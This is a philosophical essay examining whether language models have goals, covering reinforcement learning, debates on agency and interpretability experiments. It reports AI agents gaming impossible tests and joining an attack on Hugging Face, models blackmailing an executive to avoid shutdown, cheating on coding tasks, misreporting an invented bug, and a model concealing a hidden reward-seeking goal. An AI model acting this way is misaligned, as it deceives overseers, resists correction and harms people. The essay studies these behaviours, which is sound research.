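Reinforcement learning, the method in Skinner's imagined explanation, descends from Edward Thorndike's law of effect. In the 1890s, Thorndike put cats in boxes and found they gradually got faster at escaping to reach food. Engineers later turned the principle into a procedure. A program tries something, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number called the *reward*, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that well-rewarded attempts become more likely.

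Suppose that a program answers a question with either A or B, and that it chooses A with probability

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*θ*))

where *θ* is an adjustable number inside the program. When it answers A and the reward is *r*, the algorithm makes the change

*θ*(new) = *θ* + *a* × *r* × (1 − *p*)

where *a* sets the size of the step. If *θ* starts at 0, the program chooses A half the time. With *a* and *r* both equal to 1, one rewarded answer raises *p* to 0.62 and a second raises it to 0.71. A large language model has billions of adjustable numbers, but developers can train it on the same principle.

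The reward appears in the algorithm's rule, but the program never receives it as an input. Developers can switch off the algorithm after training, and the program will still favour A. So reward can shape a system's behaviour without the system representing reward, let alone wanting it. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made this point in his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target". Natural selection similarly gave people a taste for sweet things because sugar helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but someone who wants cake is not usually trying to have more descendants.

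Training by reward also leaves open what goal a system has, if it has one. Suppose developers reward a system whenever its code passes a set of tests. The system might acquire habits that usually produce good code, or it might come to represent either working code or passing the tests as something to bring about. As long as only working code passes, all three kinds of system earn the same reward. When a test is faulty, a system that aims at working code might report the fault, while one that aims at passing would look for a trick to pass it.

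The impossible tasks in OpenAI's test separated the last two possibilities in roughly this way, and the agents looked for tricks. That is some evidence that they were aiming for a passing mark. It is weaker evidence that they wanted reward, because passing a test need not bring any. Language models can have information about reward that pigeons lack, because they have read about how developers train and test them. Experimenters can study whether this information guides what the models do.

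The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues in *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* that systems trained by reward meet the conditions for a minimal kind of agency. He thinks those that also use a model of their environment to look ahead can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. The difference between these two kinds of system is close to the one psychologists draw between a rat that presses a lever out of habit and one that presses it for the food.

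### The case against goals in language models

A language model takes in text and gives a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Developers train the model to predict huge amounts of human writing, and then usually apply reinforcement learning.

Many sceptics start from the description of language models as systems that pick words by probability. In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues called them "stochastic parrots", which string words together without meaning anything. Keshet's *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that an agent can be morally responsible only if its states mean something to it and it takes its actions as its own. When someone sees a dog in the yard and thinks there is a dog there, the thought means something to her. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only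 because people interpret it that way. Keshet thinks that language models are like the thermometer, and that picking words at random from a list of probabilities is no more a choice than any other chance event.

He is right about chance, but he describes training as predicting human text and says that models don't generate their own samples during it. That is true only of the first stage. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the model's own attempts, so the consequences of those attempts shape what it does later.

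Another argument is that observers can see goals and understanding where there are none. In an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people who watched a film of two triangles and a circle moving around described a chase, a fight and an escape. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that fluent text has a similar effect, which they call "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. Users of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, credited it with understanding. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have replied that this impression soon fades with ELIZA, while the impression that language models mean something survives long conversations. Freire and colleagues answer that accuracy can decline in long conversations, and that better performance might only strengthen the illusion.

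Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in 2023 that a chatbot is best understood as playing a role. If it says it wants to survive, it is producing what a character with that desire would say, and its training text contains many such characters. They also argued that a system that acts out a desire to survive could do as much damage as one that has the desire.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, shows with an example how a role can mislead. Someone asks a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 in secret and reply only "DONE". After some further questions, the person asks which number it chose. Suppose the program always picks the most probable word until the final answer, where it picks at random. Every run then has the same text, and so the same internal state, until that answer, but the answers may differ. A model that says it chose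 7 therefore hadn't chosen 7 beforehand, but was continuing the part of someone who had. The agents in METR's investigation are harder to dismiss as playing a part, because they wrote out plans and could read them as they worked.

### The case for modest ascriptions

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that language models have robust internal representations, but that the evidence does not yet settle whether they have robust dispositions to act. A system with such representations but without such dispositions might have something like beliefs without having goals.

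In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) also doubt that a language model by itself has stable enough desires to count as an agent. They think adding a memory and a planning routine changes this. In Smallville, a simulated town, researchers gave one character the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The program stored the character's goals, observations and plans as English sentences, and used a language model to decide what the character would do next. The character went round the town inviting residents and asking what they would like to do at the party, then used their suggestions. Little besides the goal connects those conversations. The stored sentence stating the goal also seems to count as a desire for philosophers who think a desire is an inner representation with the right effects. One might object that the sentence is about a party only because English speakers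 use those words for parties, as would be true of the same sentence on a note in someone's pocket.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini have to explain why a puppet doesn't have goals too, since its movements can be just as easy to interpret. They answer that the puppeteer's thoughts about each movement explain it, and they say the same about characters in a novel. This creates a difficulty for the role-playing account of chatbots. If a model works out what a character would do by thinking about the character, then the character is a puppet, but the model has thoughts. If the model has no thoughts, then the character has no puppeteer, and the puppet explanation can't show that the character lacks goals.

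David Chalmers addressed the role-playing account in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). He argued that a thoroughly trained model can realise a character instead of pretending to be it. He called a state a "quasi-desire" if we can interpret the system's behaviour as showing the desire, whether or not the system is conscious. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposed that researchers try to read such attitudes from a system's inner workings. Leonard Dung has suggested rating artificial systems on several scales, including goal-directedness, autonomy, long-term planning and acting for reasons, so that nobody has to give a single answer about whether a system is an agent.

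In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues defend *modest inflationism*, the view that we may cautiously ascribe beliefs and desires to language models because, on some plausible theories, such states require little. A state might need only a content and the right sort of effects. They accept that such a theory could leave out much of what human belief involves, but think it still picks out a simple kind of mental state. This defence is reasonable, though readers of METR's report may take "motivated" to mean something richer. The position also starts from the fact that many people already ascribe minds to language models. That may be weak evidence, since people also ascribed motives to Heider and Simmel's moving triangles.

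### The same standard for people

Much of this dispute depends on whether an argument against goals in machines would also rule out goals in people. Sceptics may say that a mechanical explanation of a language model makes a mental one unnecessary. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that such sceptics must either accept that the same reasoning applies to people or show why it does not.

The claim that a language model is "just" multiplying numbers fails this test, because a physiologist could say that the thirsty woman's brain is just passing signals between cells. As List argues, a correct low-level description does not make a description in terms of goals incorrect. The claim that a model is just predicting the next word fails as well. A person might complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" by reasoning, and so might a model. Next-word prediction would "explain"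 any text a model produced, so we can't use it to predict which text to expect. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, thinks that nobody could make useful general predictions from a list of a network's billions of connections. If so, we have a reason to look for a shorter description, possibly one in terms of goals.

Sceptics also point to odd mistakes by models. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even when the riddle stated that the surgeon was a man. But people make similar mistakes. When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", many answer "two", even though Noah built the Ark. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that isolated failures don't show that people or models are unable to reason. Failure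 in nearly every new situation would be stronger evidence that a system can't.

Shkolnikov's argument about the source of a goal only partly passes the test. A person who reads out a misleading script deceives the listener, but the strategy came from whoever wrote the script. He argues that a goal a prompt gives to a character likewise doesn't automatically belong to the model, and he treats goals and strategies that come from training the same way. But people get their goals and strategies from genes, parents and employers, so if a goal has to originate inside its owner, nobody has one. Skinner accepted that conclusion, even about himself, but most critics of machine minds don't want to.

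The argument from our tendency to see minds shows only that our impressions are unreliable. It doesn't undermine the claim that people have goals, because we have other evidence about people, including experiments on what changes their behaviour. It removes one reason for saying that a chatbot has goals, but gives no reason to think that it has none.

Unlike people, language models have no bodies to keep alive. The woman's thirst reflects a shortage that would eventually kill her, and a language model has no comparable need. That is a good reason to deny that it has drives, and perhaps bodily feelings, but not that it has goals, since a mathematician's wish to prove a theorem doesn't correspond to any bodily shortage either.

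Language models also have little at stake. *Justice After Identity* (2026) distinguishes goals from interests. People can assign a goal to a language model, but the model usually has no lasting position in the world that the goal would serve. METR describes agents with little of their budget left agreeing to experiments that would probably wreck their own tasks. A person who sacrificed one piece of work for her colleagues would have other projects to go back to, while these agents had almost nothing else to lose or gain. Still, a goal can be brief, like the woman's desire for a drink, which lasts only until she has had one. *Justice After Identity* also acknowledges that the difference in stakes between people and these systems may shrink as developers give the systems permanent memories and long-term objectives.

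Whether a system has goals of its own depends most on how easily a prompt can change them. People also take on goals when asked, but their other wants limit what they will agree to. If changing one sentence in a prompt reverses a system's apparent goal, the goal seems to belong more to the text than to the model, though it might belong to the two together. Chalmers thinks a user talks to something that lasts as long as the conversation, not to the model, which serves many users at once. The agents at Hugging Face fall in between. OpenAI gave them their tasks, but METR found that they recognised the attack as outside those tasks and joined in anyway.

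### Goals, consciousness and moral concern

If METR is right about what the agents were trying to do, it doesn't follow that they had any experiences, or that stopping them did them any harm.

Most theories of desire do not require consciousness. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder says that on the standard theory, a desire depends on structures that motivate behaviour, and it can motivate behaviour whether or not it is conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that if we met an advanced alien species, we could know that its members had beliefs and desires without knowing whether they were conscious.

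Some philosophers have argued that states such as knowledge and desire need consciousness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini name Declan Smithies and Eden Lin among them. They also associate John Stuart Mill and Galen Strawson with the *hedonic theory* of desire, on which to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case. John Searle, whose work Keshet draws on, held that a state can have a content of its own only if it could in principle become conscious. On Schwitzgebel's less strict view, a system that behaved and reasoned in the right ways but felt nothing would be a borderline case of a believer.

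The hedonic theory has trouble explaining why someone would keep a promise out of duty while expecting no pleasure from it. But even if the theory is true, it would hardly change the dispute about METR's agents, because researchers could drop the word "desire" and ask whether the agents had an unconscious state that did everything else a desire does.

Consciousness may matter more to the separate question of whether we should be concerned for such a system. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, however, argue that even wellbeing doesn't require it. On a popular theory, someone's life goes well if she gets what she wants, and they think artificial systems can want things. They imagine a being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences, and then give it one permanent experience, of a plain white field. This seems to make no difference to how well its life is going, so they doubt that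 consciousness is what makes wellbeing possible. A critic could agree about the white field and still say that getting what you want is good for you only if you can feel something about it. Chris Heathwood similarly distinguishes being disposed to pursue something, which is what METR's evidence concerns, from being genuinely attracted to it, and thinks that only genuine attraction contributes to wellbeing.

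Freire and colleagues point out that crediting a system with planning and self-control does not imply that it can feel pain or has moral standing. People readily confuse these questions. A system can also be dangerous without having moral standing. *Justice After Identity* compares artificial systems with corporations, which governments regulate because their objectives can conflict with the public's welfare. Hugging Face's reason for keeping the agents out did not depend on whether they could feel anything.

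## Tests for goals inside artificial systems

Skinner thought that people could change an inner state only by changing the environment. In an artificial network, the inner state is a set of numbers in a computer's memory, so researchers can change it directly. They can overwrite some of the numbers, keeping the network's training and prompt the same, and see whether its output changes. To use this as a test for goals, they also need to say what it would mean for a network to have a goal.

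### Systems that would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world in a different way. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and heads left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. So

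P(cheese | heads right) = (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.70

P(cheese | heads left) = (0.75 × 0.1) + (0.25 × 0.9) = 0.30

Suppose the mouse heads right. The experimenter then puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. The two probabilities change places, and an agent that is after cheese will start heading left. It should also head left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times out of four. If the experimenter makes both changes, it should head right again.

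A rock that happens to block a pipe fails this test, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider. A thermostat fails too, because if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They say much the same about programs trained by reward, where the training process adapts to the consequences of actions but the finished program usually doesn't.

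Language models are harder to classify. Their training has stopped by the time people use them, but a user can tell a model that the heater now cools the room, and the model may then choose differently. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because people adjust when someone tells them about such a change. We can treat the news as changing the model's policy or as one more input to the same policy, and we could describe people either way too.

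Skinner could accept this definition almost unchanged, since operant behaviour meets it. The definition also suits dispositionalists, because it concerns what a system would do and doesn't require any particular internal state.

### Scoring a goal by its predictions

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from Dennett's idea that we may ascribe goals to a system when this helps us predict it. Its measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, gives a system a score for any goal we propose, written as a utility function that assigns a number to each outcome.

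1. Choose a utility function, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For each level of success, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse except how good it is at getting cheese.
3. Pick the behaviour from step 2 that best predicts what the mouse does, and measure how much better it predicts than treating every option as equally likely.

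Suppose the mouse can now see the cheese, there is no ice, and it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. With two options, the behaviours in step 2 have the form

P(towards the cheese) = e^*β* / (e^*β* + e^(−*β*))

where *β* is 0 for a mouse that moves at random and larger for one that gets the cheese more reliably. The best fit is *β* = log 2, which makes this probability 0.8. The score, using natural logarithms, is

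(0.8 × log 0.8) + (0.2 × log 0.2) − log 0.5 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because the measure counts reliable avoidance as just as goal-directed as reliable pursuit. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and a system always scores 0 for outcomes it cannot affect. Doubling every utility does not change the score. The highest possible score rises with the number of decisions, so scores from different tasks are not directly comparable.

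This is a quantitative form of interpretivism, and it has some of the same difficulties. If the cheese is equally often on either side, a clockwork mouse that always turns left scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese but 0.69 for the goal of being on the left. Researchers therefore have to restrict the goals they consider, just as Dennett needed a reason to exclude the lectern that "wants" to stay put. A toy wired to roll towards cheese would also score as high as a hungry mouse. Kenton and colleagues' test could distinguish the two, because the toy would keep rolling towards the cheese even if the ice always carried it the other way. But their test gives only a yes or a no, and MacDermott and colleagues point out that someone has to decide beforehand which variables describe the system's rules and which describe its actions.

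### Moving the coin

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported training programs by reward to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the programs still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers called this *goal misgeneralisation*, because the programs kept their abilities but seemed to use them for a goal their developers hadn't intended.

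The result is good evidence that the program was not aiming for the coin. It is weaker evidence that the program was aiming for the end of the level, because a habit of running right would have produced the same behaviour. Experimenters would have to move the end of the level as well to tell these two explanations apart.

Tom Everitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested how fully language models use their abilities. They measured how well each model did the parts of a task separately, then compared its performance on the whole task with what it could have achieved by using those abilities fully. Most of the models, which included Google's own, fell short, and encouraging prompts helped only moderately. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had models choose between many pairs of outcomes, and found that larger models' choices fitted a single utility function more closely. But Ariba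 Khan and colleagues (2025) found that models' answers to questions about cultural values shifted with the format of the question. Even perfectly consistent answers might not predict what a model does when it isn't being asked about its preferences.

A model can also fail a behavioural test because of how it receives information. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that models that miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry" may receive the word as three chunks, "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters. Likewise, a model that keeps working for a reward that has become worthless might not have the reward as a goal, or it might not have received the information that the reward lost its value.

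### Changing a plan

In the rat experiments, researchers made the food worse and watched what the rat did. A more direct test is to find a state that seems to represent the goal or plan and change it.

Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) studied a program that had learned by trial and error to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. They found internal states that showed which route the program was going to take. By altering these states, they could make it follow a longer route than it would otherwise have chosen.

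Also in 2025, Anthropic published a study of how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", states that stood for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), another Anthropic study of the company's own models, took this further. At each step, a language model's internal state is a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. For every word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers looked for the direction in which a small push makes the model more likely to output that word, immediately or later. They averaged over a thousand texts so that the direction would not depend on how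 any one text used the word. They could then list the words a model was ready to output at any point, whether or not it went on to output them.

They could also swap two words in the model's internal state. If a state extends 5 units in the "fight" direction and 1 unit in the "light" direction, the swap makes these 1 and 5 and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a couplet beginning "The soldier marched into the night", "fight" was prominent at the start of the second line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". After the swap, it ended the line with "morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" matters more than the change of rhyme because it shows that the model chose an earlier word to suit the ending it was working toward.

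In another test, the prompt listed the model's previous choices between A and B, ending with A, and included whether the outcome had made the model happy or sad. The model then had to consider whether to repeat the choice or switch. Words such as "repeat" were prominent after a happy outcome, and the model chose A, while words such as "switch" were prominent after a sad one, and it chose B. Exchanging these states between the two cases reversed both choices.

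The researchers' largest tests of this kind were of reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider and then find how many legs spiders have. Swapping "spider" for "ant" inside the model changed the answer to 6, although the prompt named neither animal. Across 50 such questions, a swap produced the answer that fitted the new word 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals worked at earlier layers of the network than swapping the numbers, as we would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number. If the "ant" direction simply contained some "6", both swaps should work at the same layers.

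### Removing the effect of training

Gurnee and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears directly on Skinner's argument for leaving out the middle link between history and behaviour. They stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through various tasks, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it to give thoughtful answers, but did not train it to behave differently in the tasks themselves. They then gave it records of an AI system failing to find a software bug and inventing one, and asked for a progress report without asking it to reflect. On a scale where 0 means openly admitting the invention and 1 means presenting it as real, the average score fell from 0.25 before training to 0.07 after.

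After the training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" were more prominent in the model's internal states. When the researchers removed the directions for 176 words of this kind, the score rose to 0.22. Removing them from the untrained model left its score at 0.25. So the trained model behaved quite differently with and without these states, even though its history was the same. Its training explains why it had the states, but anyone who predicted its behaviour from its training alone would have been wrong after the removal.

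On a different test of deception, the training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing a similar set of words raised it only to 0.23, so the training must have worked partly in another way.

The researchers also altered something like a belief. They put Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company where it could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. It wrote that the situation was a test in 71 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in none of the 180. After the researchers removed its internal directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", it wrote that the situation was a test in only 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It still did not attempt blackmail in the other 167, so its good behaviour did not depend only on recognising the test.

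### Changing an emotion

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied emotions in Sonnet 4.5, their own company's model. They had it write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal states over the stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. This gave them a direction for each emotion, such as "blissful" or "hostile". They could then *steer* the model by adding a multiple of a direction to its internal state.

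Researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Steering the model towards "blissful" while it read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering it towards "hostile" lowered the rating by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons with another would win about 77 per cent of them with "blissful" steering and 15 per cent with "hostile" steering. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering correlated strongly with how well the emotion had predicted the model's preferences without steering (*r* = 0.85).

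This resembles outcome devaluation in rats, because the experimenters changed how good an option seemed and the choice changed accordingly. But the model only said what it would prefer, whereas the rat pressed a lever. Other experiments in the same study measured what the model did. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that an early version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22 per cent of runs in scenarios like the one above. Steering towards "desperate" raised the rate and steering towards "calm" lowered it. Both kinds of steering had the same effects on how often the model cheated on programming tasks it could not complete honestly.

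### From a working state to a goal

These experiments are good evidence that the altered states affect behaviour, but it is harder to show that a state has the content its label suggests. The "desperate" direction also makes the model more likely to say "urgent" and "bankrupt", so it might represent time pressure or a lack of options. The best support for a label is a single change with many effects that all fit it. Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China" in prompts that asked for things such as the country's capital, language or continent. If the swap had only made the word "Beijing" more likely, it would not have changed the continent to Asia. Miller made a similar argument about thirst. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap gave the fitting answer 76 times, and a swap of double strength did so 101 times. The swaps failed mostly where the original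 word had not been prominent.

Even a correct label may not show which attitude the model has. A list of prominent words has no grammar, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. When Sonnet 4.5 read that the company was going to shut it down, the list included "threat", "survival" and "shutdown". A system that wanted to survive might produce that list, but so might one following a story about a character who did. The emotion directions are ambiguous in the same way. They track whichever emotion matters to the current passage, so when the model is writing about a character, they track that character's emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting neural activity that amounted to a mood of the model's own.

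A state can also be present without affecting the task at hand. When the model read a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" was prominent in its internal state whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" made the model identify the passage as French and name Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap. Someone who had only detected the word, without swapping it, would have assumed it was guiding the writing. Because the swap left the model's Spanish intact, it is also less likely that swaps work by disrupting the model generally.

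Steering is a cruder method and can have side effects. On an interventionist theory, a test of whether desperation causes cheating must not affect cheating by some other route, and strong steering might fail this condition. Moderate steering towards "anger" made blackmail more common, but strong steering led the model to reveal the executive's affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage.

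A model's written account of its motives can also differ from what is driving it. Steering towards "desperate" sometimes increased cheating while the written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues made the model begin its answer by choosing an option that it normally rejected. The word "BUT" became prominent inside the model, yet in 88 per cent of cases it went on to argue for the option. METR relied partly on written reasoning to work out why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so these results are a reason for caution about its conclusion.

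Anthropic ran most of these internal tests on its own models, which outsiders cannot examine in the same way. It did invite comments on the 2026 study of words. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness inspired that study, report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that Anthropic's paper was still changing as they wrote, partly in response to their questions. This scrutiny is useful, but it does not replace independent replication.

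### Which theories the results support

The rhyme results are the best support for the causal theory of action. A state that represents a line's ending causes the model to choose words that lead to it, much as a desire for water causes someone to cross a room. The emotion results fit the theory less well. If "desperate" raises the rate of cheating by disrupting the process that normally prevents it, as nervousness loosened the grip of Davidson's climber, it causes the cheating but is not a reason for it.

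If the swaps had failed, that would have done little to weaken the case for interpretivism or dispositionalism. Their success does help defenders of these views answer Block, because his typing machine would have no state for "spider" between the question and the answer.

Churchland would point out that these words account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's internal states. The list of words is a projection of a far richer state, as he imagined a spoken sentence might be. However, Gurnee and colleagues found that the small part of the state that corresponds to words had most of the effect on two-step reasoning. That counts against the idea that everyday concepts would be useless for explaining such a system.

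The experiments provide little evidence for or against Dretske's theory, because swapping two states shows only what they do now. To test the theory, researchers would have to follow a state through training and find out whether it gained its influence because of what it indicated. The experiments also don't show whether the models feel anything, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they do in either of its 2026 studies.

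Most of these experiments also do not show that a model has a goal of its own, since the experimenters supplied the rhyme, the puzzle and the choice between A and B. Better evidence would be a state that persists when the prompt changes and keeps directing behaviour towards the same end. Gurnee and colleagues found a possible example in a model that other researchers had trained to seek high scores from *reward models*, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. It had learned that these programs supposedly give higher scores for certain things, such as chocolate in recipes, and it concealed what it was doing from users. The words "reward" and "bias" were prominent inside this model even when someone asked it to multiply 17 by 23, and they never appeared in a version without the hidden goal. The researchers only read the words in this experiment. The next step would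 be to remove them and test whether the model stops adding chocolate to recipes.
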